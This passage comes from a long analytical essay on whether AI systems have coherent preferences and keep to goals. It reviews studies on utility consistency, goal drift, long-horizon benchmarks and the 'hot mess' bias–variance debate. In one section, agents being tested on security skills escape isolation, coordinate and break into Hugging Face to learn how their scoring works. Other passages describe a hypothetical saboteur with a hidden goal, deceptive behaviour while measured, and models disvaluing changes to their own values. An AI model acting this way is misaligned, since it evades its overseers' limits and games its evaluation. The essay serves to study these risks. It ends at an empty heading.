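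They also disagreed about whether a system can have a small amount of the ability to plan its effects on the world. Ngo thought it could, and that the amount might depend on the training data. Yudkowsky cared more about what a system needs before it can have any. He said that people in the 16th century would need the same unknown science to make one dose of an mRNA vaccine as to make a hundred million, so it would hardly matter how many you asked for.

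Ngo is right that training a system to solve hard problems doesn't automatically make it persistent, but companies will train for persistence too, because an assistant that can work for a month without losing track of its task is worth more than one that needs weekly reminders. The forgetfulness of Ngo's scientist would be a good safeguard only if people chose to keep it.

### The missing middle

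Soares took Yudkowsky to expect no long period between shallow pattern-matchers and laser-like systems, though Yudkowsky called such a period "allowed". On September 5 he predicted that people would not have AI of roughly human ability for long before someone could increase its capabilities until it destroyed the world. He guessed "less than 5 years", with some chance that he was wrong. He also suspected that making GPT-style networks larger would not lead to superintelligence before different systems ended the world, though he said he "could be wrong about that".

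Training systems to predict text has so far been a poor way to create coherent agents. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revisits an argument from early 2023 that training a system purely to predict should produce a predictor, not an agent. It says this has held through a great deal of scaling but may not continue to. This is consistent with Ngo's 2021 remark that GPT-3 could reason without being very agentic, and with Yudkowsky's view that GPT-3 lacked deep patterns and that something else would have to supply them.

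Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for completing tasks. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that this is less safe than learning to predict, and that many of the reasons for optimism about current language models have weakened over time. The essay presents alignment as less hard than Yudkowsky does, so it doesn't support everything he expected. But because training has changed, the good record of pure predictors is weak evidence about systems that learn by completing long tasks.

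AI systems have become much better at mathematics, for example. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. AI systems solved very few of these when Epoch introduced the tier in 2025, but later systems have solved many more.

In 2021 Ngo expected that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. Systems have since become extremely good at difficult mathematics and humanity has survived, which gives his view some support. But we can't tell from a score on a mathematics test whether a system has such goals. We also can't tell whether it understands mathematics more deeply than people do, as Ngo had in mind, or combines a vast memory with a long search.

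Yudkowsky had already allowed that a non-agentic superhuman theorem-prover might be much easier to build than other powerful systems, and that a shallow mind might prove a famous conjecture through memorised patterns and deep search. He doubted whether such a system could save the world. So the FrontierMath results don't refute him, but they don't confirm the more distinctive part of his theory either.

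He can also point out that the systems that do well on such problems are general-purpose language models that can write software too, which fits his claim that abilities which look separate tend to come together. This is only modest support, because developers didn't train these models on mathematics alone. Testing whether skill at mathematics brings other skills with it would require training a system on mathematics and very little else, which is closer to what Ngo had proposed.

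The speed of progress supports Yudkowsky's view more than Ngo's. Ngo hoped people would use the middle period to learn how to align AI in practice, which is harder if the systems they are studying become obsolete within a year. On the other hand, since 2021 researchers have already had a long series of systems much more capable than GPT-3, and none has made Yudkowsky's two strawberries, the task he thought would take a laser-like system.

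Yudkowsky made his guess more than five years ago, but he was counting from the arrival of AI with roughly human ability, and he didn't say how to recognise it. Someone who counts from GPT-3 can say he was wrong, although he thought GPT-3 was too shallow to qualify. If AI of roughly human ability arrived much later, or hasn't arrived yet, it is too early to judge his guess.

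## Do current AI systems have consistent preferences and keep to a goal over long tasks?

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky were mostly arguing about systems that nobody had built. Researchers can now test a language model's choice consistency by asking it thousands of questions and looking for contradictions in its answers. They can also test its persistence by giving it a job that lasts for months of simulated time and seeing whether it keeps doing what they told it to do. A model may do well on one test and badly on the other.

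### A kayak or an asteroid?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently 23 language models choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two of these and asked the model which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B".

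The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Asking about all of them would take a lot of computation, so a program picked 8,965, favouring pairs whose ranking was still uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten with the options in each order, for about 180,000 answers per model. If a model chose the kayak over a pet parrot in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for the kayak.

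They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these percentages. Their method gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for some wavering. It predicts that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ comes from the bell curve and turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1.0, the parrot 0.4 and a coffee mug −0.2, and each has a variance of 0.18. The square root of any two variances added together is then 0.6, so the model should choose the kayak over the parrot 84% of the time, and the parrot over the mug equally often. It should choose the kayak over the mug 98% of the time. A researcher who has never asked about that pair can test the prediction by asking.

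No set of utilities would predict a model's answers well if its preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and these predicted the favoured option in 92.0% of the pairs not used in the fit. The same method scored 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The predictions were generally more accurate for more capable models, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

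Cycles also became rarer, occurring less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Choosing between each pair of three options by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

A model can rank outcomes consistently without following expected utility, so Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility of each lottery with the expected utility of its prizes. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, even when the questions gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over the individual candidates, as it should be if the model has some view of who is likely to win.

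Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function is weak here, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance. The models could therefore have failed to fit one, as the random program did and the smaller models partly did. This is the kind of evidence Ngo asked for in 2021, and it partly supports Yudkowsky's prediction that large networks would come to weigh outcomes by their probability.

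The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, however, because the test used random pairs, many of which are easy. Nearly everyone prefers a kayak to an asteroid, for example. A person could get most such pairs right and still constantly contradict himself on closer choices, such as between a kayak and a canoe.

### Whose preferences are they?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that language models have their own value systems. But they also found that different models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text. So a model could pass the consistency test just by having learned how people usually rate things. Similarly, a librarian who has read thousands of reviews can tell you which of two novels critics prefer, and her answers will rarely form a cycle, even if she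 has read neither book.

To test whether the utilities correspond to something inside the models, the researchers trained simple programs to predict them from a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. The predictions were little better than chance for a small model but nearly as good as the fitted utilities for a large one. So a large model represents how good an outcome is in a form that a simple program can read, though this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it makes choices.

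Further training can change these preferences quite easily. The researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. On questions it hadn't seen, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Developers may find this encouraging, but it also suggests we shouldn't assume that a model's preferences will survive the other changes developers make to it.

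### Whichever comes first

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it took whichever they listed first. This looks like plain inconsistency, and the order of the options affected other models' choices too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, tended to take the second option when it had no clear favourite.

The researchers argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to say so. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of which option was listed first. At $3,000, where it picked whichever came first, it may have had no preference. Averaging over both orders turns such cases into a 50% preference, and across many models this made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other answers.

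Indifference is a reasonable explanation, but a preferential gap would produce the same pattern. Someone with a preferential gap between two things, as in Elliott Thornley's example of the egg and the wedding album, prefers neither, and adding a dollar to one side doesn't change that. To find out which of the two GPT-4o has, a researcher could offer it $3,050. If it is indifferent at $3,000, it should now take the money in both orders. If it still takes whichever option comes first, it has a gap. Going straight from $3,000 to $10,000 can't distinguish the two, because a large enough sum would get it to take the money in either case.

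The method therefore tests transitivity better than completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and larger models were more decisive. But a forced choice records a gap in preferences as 50–50, just as it records indifference, so averaging the answers can hide gaps. Anyone who hopes to build systems with lasting gaps, as Thornley does, would want a test that distinguishes gaps from indifference.

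### A box for "no preference"

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of people from different countries. Their most widely reported conclusion was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

They got this figure by fitting a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a is 1 for both countries and that b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as N American lives when ln(N) = 2.3, which makes N about ten. If the difference in b were half as large, N would be about three. With curves of this shape, a moderate change in how strongly a model leans towards one answer makes a large change in the exchange rate. The order of the countries is therefore easier to believe than the number ten.

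Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that even the order came from how the question was asked. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, where every point favoured one side or the other, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a middle point for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

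The two results don't strictly contradict each other. People who don't care which of two coins they get may still pick the shinier one if they have to choose. But a choice that only breaks a tie is weak evidence that a model would sacrifice ten people to save one. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they interpreted the forced choices as revealing the preferences it denied. Khan and colleagues concluded that the question format had largely produced those choices.

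It is hard to say who is right, because developers train chat models to say that all lives are equal, and a model could have learned to say so without treating lives equally in its other choices. One test would be to offer GPT-4o unequal numbers of people to save and let it decline to choose. If it values everyone equally, it should always save ten people rather than one, wherever they live. If it declined to choose between ten Americans and one Japanese person, or saved the Japanese person, the original finding would look much stronger.

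Khan and colleagues also tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in two countries.

In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters. The letters in each pair had similar content but a different tone, for example individualist in one and collectivist in the other. Telling a model that it was a career coach rather than a hiring manager or a job applicant significantly changed its ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. Asking it to give its reasons before the rating also significantly changed its ratings on three of the six.

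Humans are sensitive to such things too, and researchers have known for decades that a questionnaire's design affects the answers. A career coach and a hiring manager might also reasonably want different things from a letter. The reversed answers are harder to justify, because the questions mean the same thing in either order.

Mazeika and colleagues had made similar checks and got much more reassuring results. They asked their questions in seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and relabelled the options, and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, stayed highly correlated. The difference may arise partly because a correlation can stay high even when preferences between similarly valued outcomes are unstable. Suppose the utilities of 500 outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and rewording the question moves each of them at random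 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the old and new utilities is about 0.98. Outcomes that were far apart will rarely change places, but two that were only 0.1 apart will do so more than a third of the time.

All the models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier. The trend towards consistency held across a wide range of abilities, so later systems would probably do at least as well on the same questions. It is less clear that they would do better on close comparisons in unfamiliar formats, where the older models were weakest.

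### From answers to actions

Even if a model's answers were perfectly consistent, we couldn't tell from them how it acts. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. They then checked whether it named the painting with the highest utility, as estimated from its earlier choices. The largest models did so in more than 60% of cases. This is a weaker result than the 92% for pairs, but the test is also harder, since the model has to pick the best of many options instead of the better of two.

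The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to others. In one example, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and hard work makes the promotion more likely. If a model values Bob's hard work only for its possible results, the utility it gives the work should follow from the utilities of those results. This pattern fitted larger models better. It fitted much less well when the researchers changed the example so that hard work made promotion less likely, which suggests that the models' utilities depend on how they expect the world to work.

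But these choices were hypothetical, and the answers had no effect on whether the painting was burned or Bob was promoted. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, that each model judges an outcome against what it already assumes about the world. A model that believed cancer had been cured would place little value on being told so. "Which would you prefer?" is then partly a question about which news would be more welcome. You might be more pleased to hear that your sister has won a raffle than that a hospital somewhere has saved a stranger, and still save the stranger if you had to choose between the two.

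One of their results seems to bear directly on corrigibility. More capable models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. The researchers add that this doesn't show present models resisting changes to their values. A model may state a preference against such a change and still go along with it.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) studied how models act when they have a goal and the skills to reach it. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given. This separates a model that can't do something from one that can but doesn't.

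Suppose a student can measure a plank to the nearest millimetre and work out the best way to cut it. If she builds a shelf by guessing the lengths by eye, it will wobble even though she has the skills to build it well. To measure how fully a model uses its skills, a researcher has to test them separately, work out how well the model could do the whole job if it used them fully, and compare that with what it actually does. If its skills would let it build nine good shelves out of ten but it builds six, it isn't using them fully.

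Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that combined several abilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Of the experiments described so far, theirs comes closest to testing whether a model's parts work together, since a model can have every skill a task needs and still leave one unused. The finding also fits Wentworth's description of consequentialism without much coherence, since the models often made progress without fully using their abilities.

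*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a later test that varied an agent's surroundings. The agent coped well when the researchers changed a task without making it harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. It did worse on harder tasks, and goal-like features that were irrelevant to the task could distract it. Failures on the harder tasks are difficult to interpret, because the agent may have the right goal but too little skill. The distractions are better evidence about how well it keeps to a goal, because lack of skill is a less likely explanation when an agent pursues the wrong thing.

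### Drifting off the goal

An agent may start out pursuing its assigned goal and later drift from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave an agent a goal in its instructions, then exposed it to pressures to do something else. In some tests the environment presented competing goals, and in others the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its own. The researchers compared its behaviour with how it acted without these pressures.

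A charity might tell its manager to spend all its money on clean water, but first let her run a shop for a year to raise funds. When the year ends, she might open a second shop because she has become used to running shops, even though she remembers the clean water goal and would mention it if asked.

All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and something in their surroundings was pushing them away from their goals. Some held to their goals far better than others. The researchers also varied the set-up to look for the cause, and found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns as their context fills up. The context is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions and a record of what it has done. A language model learns by continuing text, so if the last fifty entries in the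 record are all of one kind, the natural continuation is another of the same kind.

An agent that copies its own habits may have the whole record in front of it, and that record contributes to the failure. Ngo expected a somewhat different failure from his scientific AI, which would lose track of its task because it had no long-term memory. A larger memory might therefore help Ngo's scientist but not the charity's manager. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, also treats pressure from the context as something that can undermine an agent's goals.

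Mazeika and colleagues also looked for drift. They had models read a growing portion of a record of software work and, at ten points, asked them again about seven of the outcomes. The models' utilities hardly changed. This is compatible with Arike and colleagues' finding, because the software record had nothing to do with the questions and so gave the models no reason to change their answers, whereas Arike and colleagues chose situations that encouraged models to depart from the goal. It is also easier to keep saying that you prefer a kayak to a mug than to keep acting for the same purpose while circumstances change, so a model's stated preferences can stay fixed throughout a job in which it drifts away from its instructions.

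### Minding the shop

Running a small business is a good test of persistence because no single part of it is difficult. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a simulation in which a language model operates a vending machine. It builds on a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AI systems might lack "long-term coherence" more than intelligence. Models could already beat most professional coders in programming competitions, yet companies couldn't hand over a whole job to them. Backlund and Petersson kept each step simple and made the job long because they hoped to measure long-term coherence separately from other abilities.

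They found that performance often got worse as the run went on, even though the steps got no harder. *Inherited Goal Drift* describes the result as showing that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens, roughly the length of 150 long novels.

A model that does well at each step can still fail at a long task. Suppose a model running a business has a 1% chance each day of making a serious mistake, such as treating a delivery as received when it hasn't arrived. If it always recovers by the next morning, it loses about four days' trade in a year. If it never recovers, it has only a 40% chance of getting through the first three months and a less than 3% chance of getting through the year. A one-day test would not distinguish the two models, because they differ only in whether they recover from mistakes.

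Researchers have since made such tests longer and more varied. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a second version of Vending-Bench runs for a simulated year, and another version, called Arena, has several agents compete, each running its own vending machine. Others have built simulations of online shops and a supermarket. These tests usually judge an agent by how much money it makes, and *AutoVend* warns that it is hard to tell from the final result alone why an agent succeeded or failed.

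Profit is an unreliable measure of persistence. An agent running a vending machine can make money because it keeps to a sensible plan, or because it happens to stock a popular drink in the first week and the machine then needs little attention. It can also lose money by persisting with a bad plan.

### Sixteen hours of someone else's time

The best-known measure of how AI systems handle long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added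 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR says it can measure reliably with its current tasks.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model with a horizon of 16 hours may finish such a task much faster than a person would, so the figure doesn't measure how long the model can work before it loses track of the task. The model can still fail at shorter tasks, since it succeeds only half the time at the stated length. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter.

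A system could lengthen its time horizon without becoming more attached to a goal. Suppose it has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. With a horizon of one hour, that chance is 50%. With a horizon of 16 hours, it is about 4%, because 0.96^16 is roughly a half. The system could lower that chance by knowing more, making fewer mistakes, or checking and correcting its work. Only some of this involves persistence, and none of it requires the system to want anything after the task ends.

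The task itself also does much to keep the system on course. It comes with instructions and a definite end, and if the system is writing a program, a crash shows that the work isn't finished. Similarly, many people who can't stick to a diet will finish a jigsaw, because they see the gap whenever they look at the table. To learn whether a system would keep to a goal without such reminders, a researcher has to remove them or add something that draws the system away from the goal, as Arike and colleagues did.

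Still, an agent that forgot its purpose every few minutes couldn't often finish work that takes a skilled person two days, however clever it was between lapses. Ngo expected that systems might stay forgetful if nobody trained them to remember. The rise in time horizons shows that, whatever the reason, the best systems are no longer that forgetful, at least on tasks that include frequent reminders of the goal.

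### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their computer security skills. An investigation by METR, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

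METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers seemed to matter less. This shows that agents can carry out a large operation for a modest aim.

Unlike the laboratory studies, the incident is evidence about coordination between whole agents. A majority took part, which is far more agreement than chance would produce among agents that were meant to work alone. We shouldn't assume that the 500 or so others objected, since they may never have read the messages or may have been busy with something else. The agents got into Hugging Face even though they fell well short of the coherence of a laser, in which every photon takes part.

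The agreement may also be weaker evidence about each agent than it appears. If many of the agents ran on the same model, they would tend to have the same ideas about the same problem. Once they could exchange messages, they could also copy one another. If a thousand people had reached the same plan separately, that would be much stronger evidence that the plan followed from their goals.

Whether the agents kept to their goal depends on what we take the goal to have been. OpenAI wanted them to solve certain problems within certain limits, and by that standard they had drifted a long way. If they were after a high score, they may have pursued it too persistently, since knowing how the scoring works would help them get one.

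## Do more capable models fail by pursuing wrong goals or by erring inconsistently?

Many arguments that AI could end in disaster assume that a very intelligent system would also be very coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) set out to test this assumption of "supercoherence", meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. He pointed out that humans seem to be the cleverest creatures, yet they keep changing their aims and sabotaging their own plans. When language models misbehaved, he added, they usually did something ill-conceived that they might not have done if the prompt had been worded slightly differently, and they didn't seem to have secret goals.

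He therefore proposed the opposite, the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. One of his reasons was that pursuing only a single goal is a very strong constraint, which he expected to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

### Is Google a hotter mess than a thermostat?

There was no agreed measure of coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein asked people to judge it. He recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the list for each person and didn't tell anyone his hypothesis.

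One group of people ranked living creatures, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. People also ranked AI models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that AI failures would probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Jakub replied in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that a system's influence matters more than its coherence.

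Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot because it collected the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. They mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. He also suggested that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand less of its behavior.

The disagreement came partly from the survey question, which asked how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how free it is of self-undermining behaviour. A commenter on a later LessWrong post by RobertM (2026), *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, noted that the first two wordings favour anything with a simple aim. A thermostat scores higher than Google on those because it has only one goal. Only the last wording covers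 whether Google's departments get in each other's way. The survey may therefore show little more than that intelligent entities have complicated aims.

### Two late buses

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with Alexander Hägele and three other researchers on a measure that didn't depend on opinions. *The Hot Mess of AI* separates a model's consistent errors (bias) from its inconsistent ones (variance).

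Many systems make both kinds of error at once. A bus that always arrives five minutes late has a squared error of 5² = 25, all of it bias. Another bus arrives seven minutes late on half the days and one minute early on the rest. It averages three minutes late and is always four minutes away from that average, so its mean squared error is also 3² + 4² = 25. Variance accounts for 16 of that 25, a share of 0.64.

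| Bus | Average error | Variance | Mean squared error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 minutes late | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 7 minutes late or 1 early | 3 | 16 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 1 minute late or 1 early | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows the error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues calculate it for a set of questions by adding up the variance on every question and dividing the sum by the total error.

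A passenger would much prefer the last bus in the table, even though it has the highest error-incoherence. The measure describes the kind of errors a system makes, not their size.

The researchers kept each model fixed and had it attempt every question at least 30 times, with a new random seed each time. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), a general-knowledge exam (MMLU), and repairing real software bugs (SWE-bench). The models also answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. For the exams, the researchers used a version of the decomposition designed for probabilities, and got similar results with squared errors.

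### The longer they think

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on every kind of task. When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, that share also rose with the number of actions. In an extreme case, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

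Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why their errors are less consistent after longer reasoning. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were right about as often as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, but a long one can support any of them. Someone three chapters into a detective novel may have grounds to suspect only the butler, while someone with an elaborate theory could accuse anyone in the house. Readers with elaborate theories would disagree more with each other, even if everyone reasoned equally well.

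If that is what happened, errors after long reasoning are still harder to predict, which matters to anyone who relies on the answers. But we couldn't conclude that long reasoning makes a model less coherent. Another result in the paper also counts against that conclusion. When the researchers allowed a model more reasoning, its accuracy improved and its error-incoherence usually fell slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

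Error-incoherence also fell when the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. For example, if a model had the erratic bus's errors, averaging four independent answers would cut its variance from 16 to 4 and leave its bias at 3, so its error-incoherence would fall from 0.64 to 4/13, or about 0.31. An agent often can't average its actions this way, because if it deletes a customer's files in one attempt out of four, the other three attempts don't restore them.

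### Do bigger models make messier mistakes?

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion weights. They grouped the exam questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. On easy questions, larger models also made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, the consistency of errors stayed level or fell as models grew, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

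A model's bias and variance can both fall while its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, rises. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40 on some hard questions, and a larger one has 20 and 30. The larger model has half the total error, but its error-incoherence is 0.6 instead of 0.4. Something like this happened with Qwen3. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell more slowly on the hard ones.

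RobertM objected that the paper's summary overemphasized the cases where larger models were more incoherent. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those two was his 2023 survey, and the other used tiny networks built for the purpose. He acknowledged that the evidence from real language models is mixed, and considered the effect of task length much more robust.

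### Learning to roll downhill

Hägele and colleagues used tiny networks to study a question that matters more for safety, which is whether a system learning to pursue a goal first gets the goal right or first gets good at pursuing it. They wrote a simple program that looks for the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical valley by taking small, equal steps downhill. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained networks of different sizes to predict the next step from the current position.

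They then had each network generate its own paths, 2,048 steps long, from thousands of starting points. Each step began where the previous one had ended, so small mistakes could build up. The larger networks ended closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggested to the researchers that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

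RobertM thought the small networks were just bad at following the path, not that they had a wrong objective. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found this distinction between ability and "propensity" confusing. He added that measurements on small systems have often predicted what large ones do, and that he trusted such measurements more than thought experiments.

RobertM's distinction matters here because every network learned from a program that pursued the correct goal, so nothing in the training encouraged them to pursue a different one. The experiment shows that their systematic errors declined faster than their inconsistent ones. It would be better evidence about goals if the training trajectories had been consistent with two different goals, so that a network could have learned to pursue the wrong one competently.

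### Does training favour one kind of error?

Hägele and colleagues also gave a general reason to expect inconsistent errors. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes from step to step according to fixed rules, as the weather does. Almost no such systems happen to optimise anything, so developers have to work to make a model do so. RobertM objected that the same argument would give a reason to expect language models not to write grammatical English, since almost no dynamical systems do that either. Language models do write it, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the English and said this was his point, since developers have to work for every useful property.

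RobertM said that developers are working very hard on coherence because they want systems that can complete long and difficult tasks. Sohl-Dickstein replied that developers are trying to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how much of it is bias and how much is variance.

Reinforcement learning could remove inconsistent errors more easily than consistent ones, leaving a model with fewer but more systematic errors. When a model passes a test on only some attempts, training can reward whatever it did on those, but when it fails in the same way every time, there is no success to reward. Hägele and colleagues didn't compare models at different stages of reinforcement learning to check this.

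### A new name for incoherence

RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used without a qualifier. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error would be variance, but he thought it might still coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. A broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent by the paper's measure.

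In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the researchers accepted much of this and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The researchers hadn't studied whether the errors within a single run are consistent. They later changed the term to "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper but apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy and hastily written. The revised blog post on *The Hot Mess of AI* describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures and calls the link with intelligence inconsistent.

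Another commenter thought the finding about longer tasks was trivial. Everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, the commenter argued, and there is no reason why a wrong goal should matter more on them, so the share from variance has to rise. A little algebra shows that it doesn't. Suppose a model passes a software test with probability p. The researchers count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so

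error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which for a single test equals the pass rate, p. If a harder test lowers the pass rate from 90% to 60%, error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Across several tests, it can rise while the average score stays the same only if the failures are spread more evenly. For example, a model that always passes one test and never passes another has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each of them half the time has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

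The result is therefore a real discovery about how models fail. But the same algebra supports RobertM's complaint. A model that passes a test 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99 on it, so any system that succeeds at almost everything and lapses only occasionally will look like a hot mess by this measure.

### The saboteur and the burglar

Suppose a model has a hidden goal of making its users' software fail. On each attempt at a coding task with ten tests, it breaks the code for one test, chosen at random. It passes each test 90% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.9, even though it pursued the same goal on every attempt. If it always broke the code for the same test, its error-incoherence would be 0.

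Sohl-Dickstein argued that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want. This is true if researchers record the right outcome, but they can do that only if they already suspect what the AI is after. A burglar who takes only silver but enters each house through a different window would look erratic to someone who recorded the windows and not the stolen goods. RobertM also pointed out that a deceptive AI could behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it.

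Varying the method can be the best way to reach a goal. One commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random. A footballer who always takes penalties to the left becomes predictable to goalkeepers, so he varies the side, but he is trying to score every time. The measure handles some of these cases well. On SWE-bench it depends only on which tests pass, so two very different repairs that both work count as the same.

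Bias is also an unreliable sign of a wrong goal. A model that knows nothing about a question may assign each of the four options a 25% chance on all 30 attempts. Its variance is then 0, so its error is perfectly coherent by this measure, even though the error comes only from ignorance.

One commenter defended treating variance as evidence about goals. Some alignment researchers fear that training will make a system highly capable without determining what it uses those capabilities for. Such a system should fail competently and consistently, like the game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin. A system that picked a new goal every day would keep undoing its own work and wouldn't seem very capable. The commenter therefore took scattered failures as evidence against this scenario, but only as extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

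The argument is reasonable for a system that has to build on its earlier work, but separate runs of a language model often don't build on each other. A taxi driver might choose a random destination every morning and drive there whatever his passengers tell him. His destinations over a month would look like noise, but each day he would be following a plan, and his passengers would end up in the wrong town. To rule out similar behavior in language models, researchers would have to measure whether the errors within a single run fit together, a kind of consistency that Hägele and colleagues hadn't studied.

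### Longer jobs and later models

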